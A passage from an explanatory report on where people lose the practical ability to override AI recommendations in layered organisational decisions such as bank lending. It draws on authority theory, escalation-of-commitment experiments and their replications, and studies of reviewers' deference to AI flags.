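# Where people lose the ability to override AI recommendations in multi-stage organisational decisions

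## What an override is and what it requires at each stage

Organisations use AI systems to recommend decisions, for example by scoring loan applicants, ranking job candidates or flagging benefit claims. In a large organisation, more than one employee usually decides what to do with a recommendation. A first reviewer reads it, a supervisor or committee approves it, the organisation spends money or sends a notice, and someone may later hear an appeal. A layered decision is one that passes through several stages like these, before and after it takes effect, each with its own people and powers.

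Organisations rely on the people at these stages to catch a wrong recommendation, but their chances of doing so change as the case progresses. At the start, a refusal disrupts little because no one has acted on the recommendation, but the evidence that it is wrong may be weak. The evidence often improves later, but by then the organisation has paid out money and several colleagues have approved the decision.

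An override is a human decision that departs from the AI system's recommendation and changes what the organisation does. An analyst who records doubts in a file that nobody acts on has dissented but has not overridden the recommendation. Approving a loan that the system recommended refusing is an override, and so is refusing one that it recommended approving. The override rate is the share of recommendations that people depart from, and it does not by itself show whether they were right to do so.

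### A loan in five stages

Bank lending is a convenient example because its stages are distinct and the stakes are financial. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's (ECB) supervisory board, said that more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision already use AI in some form. The European Banking Authority's lending guidelines cover both granting and monitoring loans, and address automated models in credit decisions. Supervisors held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), these banks reported that their models support human decisions, except for small retail loans, which they sometimes automate. This evidence is self-reported and comes from a small sample.

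Suppose a bank's model recommends lending 1 million euros to a manufacturing firm. People would normally review a loan of this size, and an override takes a different form at each stage.

| Stage | Who acts | What an override looks like | What it requires there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Analysis | A credit analyst | The analyst advises refusal or other terms, and the bank follows the advice | The firm's own documents and the hours to read them |
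| 2. Supervision | The analyst's supervisor | The supervisor rejects the case or sends it back | A view of the firm that does not come only from the score and the analyst's memo |
| 3. Approval | A credit committee | The committee votes no or attaches conditions | Papers that arrive early enough to question |
| 4. Payment | The officer who releases each instalment | The bank withholds the instalments still to come | A contract term that permits this |
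| 5. Monitoring | A monitoring officer | The bank demands early repayment, renegotiates, or writes the loan off as a loss | Warning signs that appear while there is still money to recover |

The credit committee is a gate, meaning a scheduled point at which a project or case needs approval to continue. Payment and monitoring often have no gate, so the next instalment goes out unless someone raises an alarm.

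Powers also differ between stages. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, treats authority as specific to an action, so one person may have permission to recommend, another to approve, and a third to stop. The analyst in the example can recommend refusal but cannot refuse, so the analyst's objection becomes an override only if it is upheld at two further stages.

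### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, control over the decision, and presents an economic model of how one person can hold the first while another holds the second. In the model, a superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but she will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants.

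In the model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The subordinate learns what each project would yield with probability *e*, the superior with probability *E*. Her best project earns her a profit of *B*. The subordinate's favourite earns her α*B* on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests match. If she is informed, she picks her own best project. If she is not, she approves whatever the informed subordinate proposes, since some projects are bad enough that choosing blind would be worse. Before the cost of her own investigation, she can therefore expect

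*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Raising *E* by one unit is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to the superior. This is three quarters of *B* when α and *e* are both 0.5, but only about a tenth when both are 0.95. The better the subordinate, the less she gains by finding out for herself, and the more often she signs what she has not checked.

Overload and urgency both reduce how closely a superior examines a proposal. A superior with too many subordinates has less attention for each. One who can start investigating only after the proposal arrives will investigate briefly when the decision is urgent, and not at all if α is high enough.

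Part of Aghion and Tirole's theory does not carry over to AI, because they were writing about people. Their subordinate has private interests and works harder when the superior interferes less, and neither is true of a credit-scoring model. Their argument about the superior's information still applies, because it does not depend on the subordinate's motives. A supervisor who has not studied the manufacturing firm, and who knows that the model is usually right, has a sound reason to approve its recommendation. The model then holds real authority over the loan, although the supervisor signs for it. This is an inference from theory, and it would hold even for an unbiased supervisor.

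In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), an economist's study of AI in management decisions, Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. Tony Bader, a company executive, makes the same point in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) with the example of a credit officer who approves a loan after software has ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default. Bader's piece is commentary and offers no measurements, but Park reports experiments on large language models. In these, the vendor's training to follow set values made one model much less able to change its recommendation when the business context gave a legitimate reason to. Where a company buys such a model, some of the real authority may therefore sit with the vendor. That concern applies less to the loan example,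 since no bank in the ECB's workshops reported using generative AI for credit scoring and most had built their scoring models in-house.

### What a feasible override needs

An override is feasible when someone has the authority, information and time to make it, can accept the effort and consequences involved, and can still change the outcome. An organisation can meet any of these five requirements formally but not in practice. The requirements draw on two frameworks for human oversight of AI. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) requires that overseers can affect the outcome, know enough about the situation, control their own actions and have intentions that fit the role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a person's capability to intervene from the feasibility of the intervention, which depends on factors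 such as effort, delay and reputational damage. It also warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. Both papers are conceptual and do not measure how often real workplaces meet these conditions.

An overseer needs authority to override a recommendation. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. The phrase "human in the loop" usually suggests that a person takes part in the decision, but at some banks in the ECB workshops it meant only that an employee would explain the credit decision to a customer who asked. Authority can also be lost when several people share it. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring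 process with two designated overseers and found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

Information is easier to fake, because a thick file can still contain nothing that would reveal an error. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* requires that the person approving be able to inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and then override or escalate. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming ceremonial. If a supervisor reads a score, an explanation of the score and a memo that starts from the score, all three documents depend on the same source. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), the supervisors' own account of the workshops, notes that a few banks seemed to lack full transparency about how some of their models reach results. Machado argues that a bank cannot truly control a model if it cannot explain the model's behaviour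 in terms that matter for the decision.

Time set aside for review counts only if it comes early enough and lasts long enough for reviewers to find something out. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report if they become involved only when they receive the documents. A credit committee that receives forty files the evening before it meets is in the same position, whatever its terms of reference allow.

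A person must be able to bear the effort and consequences of overriding a recommendation. In many systems, accepting one takes a click, while overriding it takes a written justification and a conversation with the head of department, and may mean missing a target. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. Bader argues that oversight becomes ceremonial once managers must defend every departure from a recommendation. This seems too strong as a general rule, since a bank has good reason to ask why someone overrode its model, but it is a problem when only overrides need defending.

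Finally, the outcome must still be open to change. A monitoring officer may have full authority, excellent information and ample time, but the borrower may have already spent the money and gone bankrupt. The officer can still correct the record and have the model retrained, which may protect the bank from future bad loans but won't recover the money already lost.

These gaps also make override rates hard to interpret. Aghion and Tirole warned that measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates requires a correction for self-censorship, because people do not propose what they expect to be rejected. An analyst who expects the committee to accept the model's recommendation may not object to it, and the committee's low override rate will then look like agreement.

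### When an override is worth making

An override can be feasible and still be a bad idea. At any stage *k*, it is worth making for the organisation when

*p* × *L* > *c* + *r*,

with each term taking the value it has at that stage.

The variable *p* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, given the evidence available at the time. It is a judgement about the individual case, so it can be high for an unusual borrower even if the model has a good average record. The variable *L* is the loss that can still be avoided, and *c* is the cost, mostly in staff time, of examining the case and justifying a departure from the recommendation. The reversal cost, *r*, is what the organisation must pay or give up to undo actions already taken on the recommendation, such as compensation for a broken contract.

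An example with invented figures shows how this applies to the analyst at stage 1. The analyst learns that the manufacturing firm's largest customer is about to leave, a fact missing from the model's data, and estimates a 20% chance that the recommendation is wrong. If it is wrong, the firm will default and the bank will recover 600,000 euros of its million, so *L* is 400,000. Checking the story and writing it up will cost 5,000 in staff time. The bank has promised nothing yet, so *r* is zero. The left side is 80,000 euros and the right side is 5,000, so the override is worth 75,000 on average.

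The condition leaves out the income that the bank forgoes if the recommendation was right. If a sound loan would earn a profit of 30,000, an 80% chance of losing that profit has an expected cost of 24,000, which reduces the advantage to 51,000. The answer here stays the same, but this item could change it in a closer case.

The person deciding also faces a personal burden, *b*, which is the effort, blame or career risk of overriding. An awkward meeting or a missed target counts towards *b* because it falls on the analyst, whereas staff time counts towards *c* because the bank pays for it. The analyst receives none of the 75,000 euros, so even a modest *b* can stop an override that the bank would want, unless the bank rewards good overrides or at least tolerates them.

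### Persistence, deference and good reasons to do nothing

Several terms from psychology and economics describe how people come to let a recommendation stand. A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. The condition above excludes sunk costs because it counts only avoidable losses and future costs. Escalation of commitment means persisting with a course of action, or adding resources to it, after evidence that it is failing. Entrapment is escalation through a series of small steps, each taken partly to justify or recover the earlier ones. A loan paid in instalments offers many such steps. Researchers developed these ideas mostly by studying human decisions, before AI recommendations were common.

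Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This differs from the rubber-stamping in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the superior approves because she has no better information.

Letting a recommendation stand is sometimes the right choice. The recommendation may be right, and Sterz and colleagues note that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override accurate outputs. Reversal may also cost more than it saves. Aghion and Tirole analysed this case as "contingent delegation", in which a subordinate starts a project without prior approval and the superior can stop it later, but only at a cost. She stops it when the gain from changing course is large and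 lets it run when the gain is small, even though she would have chosen differently at the outset. If withdrawing halfway through the payments would cost the bank 100,000 euros in penalties and legal fees and save it 60,000 on average, the bank should keep paying, even if the whole committee now regrets approving the loan.

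## Why people persist with a failing course of action

Escalation of commitment, which psychologists and economists have studied since the 1970s, is persistence with a failing course of action that the cost of stopping does not explain. The term does not cover a bank that soundly keeps paying a borrower because withdrawing would cost more than it saves. Escalation mostly affects the payment and monitoring stages of a multi-stage decision, when an officer has to stop something that colleagues have already begun. In only one set of experiments did a computer make the earlier choice, so applying the rest of this research to AI recommendations is an inference.

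### Staw's experiment

The research on escalation of commitment begins with *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), an experiment by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw. He asked 240 business students to play a senior finance executive at a fictional company with 10 million dollars of extra research money. Half of them studied the accounts and chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, should get it. The others learned that a previous executive had already chosen. The students then read that the funded division had done either well or badly over the next several years. Finally, they split another 20 million dollars between the two divisions.

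Students who had chosen the funded division themselves and then seen it fail gave it about 13 million on average, or roughly two thirds of the money. An even split would have given it 10 million. In the other three groups, where the division had succeeded or someone else had chosen it, the averages were between about 8 and 10 million. Students gave extra money, on average, only when they had made the choice themselves and it had turned out badly.

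Staw explained this persistence as self-justification. People who think of themselves as competent find that belief hard to reconcile with having just caused a loss. Putting more money into the division lets them hope that their first choice will prove right, while moving the money elsewhere would mean admitting that it was wrong.

The experiment did not establish that 13 million was too much, since a failing division might need research money more than a thriving one. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) point out in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* that researchers usually cannot define the correct amount in such exercises, so they use people who did not make the first decision as an impartial benchmark. Staw measured a gap between two groups who had read the same figures. This gap, called the responsibility effect, is evidence that something besides the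 figures influenced the students, but it does not show which group decided better.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Other explanations compete with self-justification, and they lead to different predictions about who will persist and when. These differences matter to an organisation that wants people to stop bad decisions, because a remedy for one cause may have no effect on another.

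| Explanation | Why the person continues | What it predicts for a failing loan |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Stopping would concede a bad choice | The officer who approved the loan persists, and a successor does not |
| Loss framing | A gamble looks better than a certain loss | Anyone who still counts the earlier payments as a loss to recover persists |
| Nearness to completion | Finishing has become the goal | Persistence grows as the last instalment approaches |
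| Reputation | Stopping looks weak or fickle to others | Persistence grows when colleagues are watching |

Loss framing comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh risks. The theory assumes that each further euro lost hurts a little less than the one before. Suppose the bank from the earlier example has paid the manufacturing firm 400,000 euros, and the firm is now in trouble. If the bank withholds the next 200,000, it loses the 400,000 for certain. If it pays, the firm has a 30% chance of surviving and repaying everything, and a 70% chance of failing and costing the bank 600,000. Leaving interest aside, the average loss from paying is 420,000, so the bank should stop.

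If the square root of a loss, in thousands of euros, measures how much it hurts, the certain loss scores 20 and the gamble scores 0.7 × √600, or about 17, so the gamble feels like the better option. An officer who comes to the case fresh and regards the 400,000 as gone sees a 30% chance of gaining 400,000 and a 70% chance of losing 200,000. If gains are scored the same way, the gamble comes to 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 14.1, or about −4, so this officer stops. The two officers have the same figures and the same attitude to risk, but they measure gains and losses from different starting points.

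The example also shows why Staw's result cannot distinguish self-justification from loss framing. In the prospect-theory account that Schultze and colleagues describe, only people who made the first decision see bad news as a loss. Both explanations therefore predict the same gap between these people and those who had no part in the decision.

The effect of being close to completion is hard to separate from the effect of money already spent, because a project that has used 90% of its budget is usually nearly finished. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) cites a 1990 experiment in which people's willingness to spend more rose linearly with the share of the budget already spent, and notes that other researchers suspect such results mix the two causes. Some of this persistence is sensible. If a half-built system needs 100,000 euros more and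 will be worth 300,000 when finished, the company should finish it, however much it has already wasted.

Persisting with a failing course of action can make a person seem more trustworthy. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2022), in *Staying the course*, tested this in three experiments with 3,888 participants. Observers learned whether a decision-maker had stuck with a failing course or dropped it, then decided how much money to entrust to that person. They entrusted more to those who had stuck with it. The observers had some reason to do so, since people who persisted also returned more of the money entrusted to them.

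An officer who stops a loan may therefore be trusted less, even if everyone agrees that the loan was bad. In the terms of the earlier cost comparison, this raises *b*, the personal cost of an override, and leaves the bank's costs unchanged. The experiments did not involve AI recommendations. Colleagues may forgive someone who abandons a model's choice more readily than someone who abandons their own, or they may suspect the person who overrides a model of thinking they know better.

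### What the pooled studies found

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), pools the results of many studies to weigh the causes of escalation proposed over 35 years and the theories behind them. If responsibility drives persistence, people who made the first decision themselves should persist more than people who were merely told they had made it. The meta-analysis found no difference in escalation between studies that let participants make the first decision and studies that assigned it to them, which fits poorly with the responsibility effect.

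Roth and colleagues pooled 98 measurements of the sunk-cost effect from research published between 1976 and 2013. They separated two kinds of decision that earlier authors had treated as one. In a utilisation decision, a person has already paid in full and only chooses whether to use what they bought, such as a theatre ticket when a better invitation comes up for the same evening. In a progress decision, such as one made in the later stages of a loan or a software project, a person has to put in more money to get anything back.

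The pooled evidence clearly showed a sunk-cost effect, and its size depended on the kind of decision. In utilisation decisions, the effect weakened as time passed after the payment. Roth and colleagues mention one older experiment on progress decisions, by Staw and Fox, in which the effect varied from round to round but did not fade. If that result is typical, a bank cannot rely on delay alone to weaken its commitment to a loan.

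The effect was particularly strong among students and young people, so it may be weaker in a credit committee than in a psychology class. Familiarity with economics did not reliably reduce it across studies. Bank employees trained in economic decisions still favoured a holiday they had paid more for, but MBA students and certified accountants made better decisions than psychology students about continuing a property project.

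Most escalation experiments ask people to imagine spending money, which limits what a meta-analysis of them can show. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), a set of experiments built on poker, cites a study by Negrini and colleagues (2020) that compared hypothetical and paid versions of the same task. Larger earlier investments made people more likely to continue in the hypothetical version, but less likely to continue when they could lose real money. In another experiment, a computer game in which players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, most players ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. The sunk-cost effect is well established in hypothetical decisions, but the evidence is much less consistent when the stakes are real.

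### How Staw's result has fared

Doubts about Staw's original finding arose early. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) observed no escalation when they reran the group that had produced his striking average, in which people had made the first choice and then received bad news. Some participants cut the failing division's funds, and others split the money about evenly. Singer and Singer ran only one of the four groups, however, so they could not check whether people without responsibility for the first choice would have given even less. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad outcomes both contributed to escalation. But escalation also occurred without them, which is hard to explain if self-justification is the only cause.

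*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest failure to replicate Staw's result. The study had 365 participants and also tested whether people who are good with numbers, or inclined to reflect before answering, resist escalation better. Participants did not escalate; they put more money into the more promising project, as a textbook would advise. Because this was a direct attempt to repeat Staw's result with a larger sample, it deserves at least as much weight as the original.

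In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021), Martens and Orzen rebuilt the experiment under the rules of experimental economics. They varied whether people had made the earlier investment, whether the news about it was good or bad, and whether that news came with a financial gain or loss. People reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. Responsibility mattered in combination with an actual loss, which fits loss framing at least as well as it fits wounded pride. Men and women also behaved differently.

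Two further replication attempts had mixed results. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry on Staw's paper *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, classes a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. The first of that study's two experiments found no evidence that the effect is stable over time. The entry also lists Białek and colleagues' study as a failure, and it lists no full successes. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was registered in advance, found partial support for Staw's claims about personal responsibility. Advance registration matters in this field because an experimenter with several groups and measures can otherwise pick out the comparison that worked.

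These results rule out the strong version of the theory, in which anyone who starts a project and sees it fail will predictably invest more money in it. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which responsibility sometimes increases persistence, more plausibly when a loss is at stake, and by an amount that varies a good deal with the study design. An organisation should neither assume that the person who approved a recommendation is unable to drop it nor rely on that person to be impartial.

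People responsible for a failing decision tend to overrate evidence for continuing it. A much-cited 1987 study had suggested that they also look for information that supports their choice. Schultze and colleagues repeated that study with a larger sample, then ran two more experiments with an improved method, and found no such bias in any of the three. But in two experiments, participants who had made the initial decision rated information in favour of reinvesting too generously, and this accounted for part of the extra money they put in.

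Schultze and colleagues offer a reason for the difference. Balanced searching is easy to do deliberately, since a person only has to request as many critical documents as supportive ones. Balanced weighing is harder because people scrutinise conflicting information more closely and so find more faults in it, and they can do this unconsciously. A monitoring officer could request and read every warning report on the manufacturing firm and still conclude that the firm is recovering. An audit of the file would show that the officer had consulted the right evidence.

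### Favouring a choice without having made it

People usually favour the option they choose. In Staw's design, the responsible group therefore consisted mostly of people who favoured the funded division, while the group that inherited the decision included both people who would have chosen that division and people who would have chosen the other. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, argued that this difference could produce the responsibility effect by itself.

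Suppose people who favour a division give it 12 million dollars and people who do not give it 8 million, regardless of who made the first decision. If 90% of the people who made the first decision favour the division, they give it 11.6 million on average. If half of the people who inherited that decision favour the division, they give it 10 million on average. The groups differ by 1.6 million even though responsibility for the first decision has no effect on how much anyone gives.

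Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether being responsible for a choice makes people persist with it, in one experiment on reinvesting money and another on how long people stuck with a strategy for a task. They also measured which option participants preferred. Participants who had made the first choice favoured it more strongly, and those who favoured it persisted more. Once the researchers took preferences into account, responsibility had no further effect. Because of this preference effect, people who agreed with the first choice but had not made it reinvested and persisted about as much as people who had.

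Later evidence supports the claim that preference increases persistence, but not the claim that it fully explains the responsibility effect. Sleesman and colleagues found that preference had a small positive effect across the studies they pooled, and judged it too weak to account for the whole responsibility effect. In the poker experiments, players said before the game whether they would bet on each hand. Preference and responsibility independently increased their persistence.

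The preference effect may be the most important finding in this literature for AI recommendations. Suppose a model recommends the loan to the manufacturing firm, and its explanation convinces the analyst. She did not originate the recommendation, but she now favours the loan, and participants in her position in the 2009 experiments persisted as much as those who had chosen for themselves. Suppose a second analyst doubted the loan but approved it because forty other files were waiting. She should find it easier to withdraw when the firm's sales fall, although the bank's records would show the same approval in both cases.

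Applying this finding to AI recommendations is an inference, because Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did not test persuasion by a machine. It assumes that a preference acquired from an AI system works like one that a person already had. An acquired preference might be shallower and disappear with the first bad news, but other research suggests how it could last. In a 2010 entrapment experiment described by Schultze and colleagues, participants read comments on their initial choice before any bad news arrived. They thought up further arguments for the favourable comments and rebutted the critical ones, and those who did this more persisted longer afterwards. An analyst who spends an hour turning a model's recommendation into a persuasive memo for the credit committee is doing something similar, and will have counterarguments ready when the first warning comes.

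The effect could also distort the evidence an organisation uses to judge the recommendation. In two studies from the 1980s that Schultze and colleagues cite, people who had selected a job applicant later rated that person's poor performance more favourably than people who were not involved in the hiring. A manager who enthusiastically accepts an AI system's top-ranked candidate may later overrate both the employee and the system. Neither study measured whether the generous ratings led to worse decisions.

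### How small steps add up

Staw's students faced one large decision. Loans, software projects and benefit cases more often go wrong gradually, by entrapment.

The economist Martin Shubik described an extreme case in *The Dollar Auction Game* (1971). An auctioneer offers a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay and gets nothing. Suppose two people raise each other by five cents at a time until one has bid 95 cents and the other 90. The lower bidder will lose 90 cents by stopping, but can break even by bidding a dollar if the rival then gives up. The rival would lose 95 cents by giving up, and so has the same reason to bid $1.05.

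Each raise adds ten cents to what the trailing bidder stands to pay, and wins a dollar if the rival stops. If *q* is the probability that the rival stops, one more raise is worth making when

*q* × 1.00 > 0.10.

This condition does not depend on the amount already bid. Two bidders who ignore their sunk costs, and who each think there is a 15% chance that the other will give up, will keep raising at two dollars, at five and at twenty. People can therefore become trapped without being irrationally attached to money they have already spent. Each step can look reasonable to the person taking it even though the whole series is ruinous. The bidders' mistake is to take the decisions one at a time, or to enter the auction at all.

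Lending in instalments can have the same structure as a bidding war. A payment officer who releases another 50,000 euros to protect a million already lent may be right about that payment, and about the next one, while the bank's total exposure grows past anything the committee would have approved at the start. Unlike a rival bidder's chances, which may stay the same, a borrower's usually change with the evidence, so the credit officer can learn something between instalments if someone checks that evidence.

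Jeffrey Rubin and Joel Brockner studied this problem in their 1975 experiments, in which students worked on a crossword puzzle for a cash prize that shrank over time. Students could wait in a queue for a dictionary that would have made the puzzle much easier, but it never came. They waited longer when the prize shrank slowly, when they believed they were near the front of the queue, and when nothing showed them how much they had already lost. Slow, poorly displayed losses are common in organisations. For example, a failing loan may cost a bank a little more each month, while the bank's report lists only the current month's loss.

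Brockner, Shaw and Rubin (1979) varied what happened when a person did nothing. Participants could spend their own stake for a chance at a larger prize. In one version, spending continued until the participant stopped it. In the other, it stopped unless the participant chose to continue. People spent more when continuing was automatic. The finding applies directly to loan instalments that continue by default, and a gate reverses that default by requiring approval to continue. However, the participants were spending small sums in a laboratory. Continuing could also become automatic again if people grant approval by habit.

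Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When action-inaction framing leads to higher escalation of commitment*, proposed that bad news makes people want to do something, whatever it is. They described the same choice in two ways. For some participants, continuing was the action and stopping meant doing nothing; for others, stopping was the action. People escalated more when continuing was described as the action. The pooled difference was modest, at d = 0.37, where d is the gap between the two groups in standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw continuing as the action would show more escalation than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time.

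The two results are compatible because Brockner and his colleagues changed what happened if nobody decided, while Feldman and Wong required every participant to decide and changed only the wording of the options. An organisation can run into both problems with the same loan. Instalments go out by default for months because nobody is obliged to review them. Then the bad news reaches the credit committee, whose members feel that they must act, and a "rescue package" for the borrower sounds more like action than letting the loan lapse. The way an AI system labels its options could have a similar influence, for instance if it offers "increase support" beside "take no further action". Feldman and Wong did not test such a system, but the wording they varied is also something that software determines when it drafts the options.

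### When a computer made the earlier choice

The poker experiments in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* come closest to the situation of someone who takes over a decision from an algorithm. Unlike participants in older work, players earned real money based on their results, and the researchers told them truthfully how the game worked. Players held two cards, saw some shared cards, and either paid to reveal the next one or quit. The computer could calculate the chance of losing from the visible cards, so the researchers could say exactly when continuing was a mistake, which Staw could not.

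In the first experiment, 51 players made up to five bets on each hand. In half of the hands, the computer had already placed between one and four bets at random. When the chance of losing was the same, players were more likely to continue after their own bets than after the computer's, and the difference was larger for bad hands. But players may have distrusted a hand they knew had been picked at random. They had also seen more cards by the later bets, so responsibility and certainty both varied with the stage of the game.

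The second experiment, with 49 players, dealt with both problems. Each hand now had one initial bet of 50 points and one further bet of 100. The player made the initial bet in some hands, and one of two computer advisers made it in the rest. An adviser named "Random" bet half the time, whatever the cards. One named "Maximize" bet only when the player's chances of winning or drawing beat the chances of losing, and the players knew this. The second bet always belonged to the player. Quitting at that point kept 100 points, and continuing paid 300 for a win, so with a probability *p* of losing, and leaving aside rare ties, a player should continue when

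300 × (1 − *p*) > 100,

that is, when *p* is below two thirds.

Players continued most often after their own initial bet, when the odds of continuing were about 5.9 times as high as after the random adviser's bet. The odds were about 1.7 times as high after the optimal adviser's bet. If players would have continued with a hand half the time after the random adviser's bet, they would have continued roughly 63% of the time after the optimal adviser's and 85% after their own. A third experiment, preregistered and run online with 80 players, found the same order with smaller gaps. The odds were about 1.5 times as high after the optimal adviser's bet and 2.7 times as high after the player's own. The results held after adjusting for which hands players had favoured in advance.

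People persisted less with a good algorithm's choice than with their own, even though they knew the algorithm's was better. This suggests that AI involvement may weaken one cause of escalation. A loan officer who feels that the model chose the loan has less to justify by continuing it.

Weaker persistence can also lead people to give up too early. Players who took over from a computer abandoned good hands too often, while players who had chosen for themselves kept bad ones too often. An organisation whose staff feel no ownership of an AI system's recommendations might see more overrides, some of which would end projects that deserved to continue. In the poker game, players still did best on average after the optimal adviser's bets, partly because those bets started them with better hands, an advantage that a less reliable adviser would not have given them.

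Players also trusted a bet more when they believed the optimal adviser had placed it rather than the random one, even though the visible cards were all they needed to work out their chances of winning. The researchers allow that this may be a reasonable rule of thumb. In a bank it often would be, because a good model may have information about a borrower that the officer lacks. But it could also lead an officer to stick with a recommendation after newer evidence has made the model's original judgement irrelevant.

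In the third experiment, half of the players saw their results as points gained from zero, and half saw the same results as points lost from a starting balance. Those who saw losses were more likely to continue. The increase came mainly in hands that a computer had started, particularly bad ones, so players' persistence differed less between those hands and the ones they had started themselves. An earlier study of three-person groups found that responsibility had a larger effect when results were framed as losses, so this interaction needs further testing. If the third experiment's result holds, staff who inherit a model's decision will be less detached when the organisation presents the case to them as a loss to recover.

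The poker findings may not carry over well to credit decisions. The players were mostly in their early twenties, played for a few euros, and did not have to justify their choices to colleagues or in a memo. Most importantly, the computer "advisers" placed the bet themselves, and the player took over afterwards. When an AI system recommends a loan, the analyst has to agree or refuse. Once she agrees, she has chosen the loan herself and signed for it, and she may no longer feel the detachment that the players felt from the computer's bets.

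## How a recommendation affects its first human reviewer

An override disrupts the organisation least when the first reviewer makes it, because there is nothing yet to undo. But software may already have decided which cases she sees, and disagreeing with its recommendation can take extra time or harm her reputation. Researchers have studied this stage directly, with AI systems and with the simpler statistical scores that courts use, so conclusions about it rely less on older psychology research than conclusions about escalation do.

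### Obstacles that exist before the review starts

A reviewer can override only the decisions that reach her. If software ranks 400 job applicants and shows a recruiter the top 20, she can reject any of those 20, but she cannot select a good candidate ranked 150th. The firm's records will show no overrides of the 380 exclusions, because nobody had the chance to override them.

Figures from a company that produces AI-generated video advertisements suggest how many problems people could miss if they reviewed only what an AI flagged. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's review process. AI checkers flag possible problems with each ad, such as a wrongly drawn product or a false claim in the script. Human reviewers then accept or reject each flag and add any problems the software missed. Reviewers marked a script problem in 88 reviews,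 and in 60 of these the AI checker had passed the script. If the company had asked people to check only flagged scripts, they would not have checked the scripts in those 60 reviews.

A recommendation that reaches the reviewer becomes her starting point. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites two experiments in which people stayed closer to an algorithm's recommendation when they saw it at the outset than when they gave a provisional judgement before seeing it.

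Time pressure makes the AI's findings more important. When the findings were hidden, one of the ad reviewers spent a median of 4.4 minutes per ad on the first 20 ads and 1.5 minutes per ad on the last 20. The share of scenes in which this reviewer marked the product as wrong fell from 25% to 12%. On the same ads with the findings visible, the share stayed between 50% and 61%. These figures come from one reviewer, but they fit the common experience that tired checkers look where someone has already pointed.

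Rejecting a recommendation can also take more work than accepting it. Officials who use the UK Home Office's tool for prioritising immigration cases have to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one, according to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a similar imbalance. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. All participants could mark a figure as wrong, but half then had to find and enter the right one. Those participants made fewer corrections, so they let more wrong figures through but also changed fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% in the other group, and the difference disappeared in the researchers' full statistical model.

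The extra work discouraged good and bad overrides alike, so whether such a rule helps an organisation depends on which kind its reviewers make more often. Unlike looking up a number, writing a justification may help a reviewer notice that her objection is weak, or it may put her name on a document that someone can use against her later.

### When a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

A recommendation gives a reviewer information, and a sensible reviewer adjusts her beliefs accordingly. McLaughlin and Spiess add a second effect in their economic model, where a reviewer who wrongly departs from the recommendation suffers an extra personal loss that she would have avoided by making the same mistake on the system's advice.

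Applied to lending, the model works as follows. Refusing a firm that would have repaid costs the bank a forgone profit, *F*. Lending to a firm that defaults costs it a loss, *D*. If *x* is the probability of default, an analyst with no recommendation in front of her should lend when the expected loss from lending, *xD*, is no greater than the expected loss from refusing, (1 − *x*)*F*. That is the case when

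*x* ≤ *F* / (*F* + *D*).

With the earlier figures, a profit of 30,000 euros and a loss of 400,000, she should lend at any default risk up to about 7%.

Now suppose the system recommends refusal. If the analyst lends anyway and the firm defaults, she experiences a loss of *D* + Δ, where Δ is the extra cost of having been wrong against advice. She will therefore lend only when

*x* ≤ *F* / (*F* + *D* + Δ).

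Suppose a packaging firm applies for a loan on these terms and the system recommends refusing it. The analyst visits the firm and learns that it has just signed a long contract with a reliable customer, which the system's data do not include. Even after allowing for the system's recommendation, she puts the risk of default at 5%. At that risk, lending would earn the bank 8,500 euros on average.

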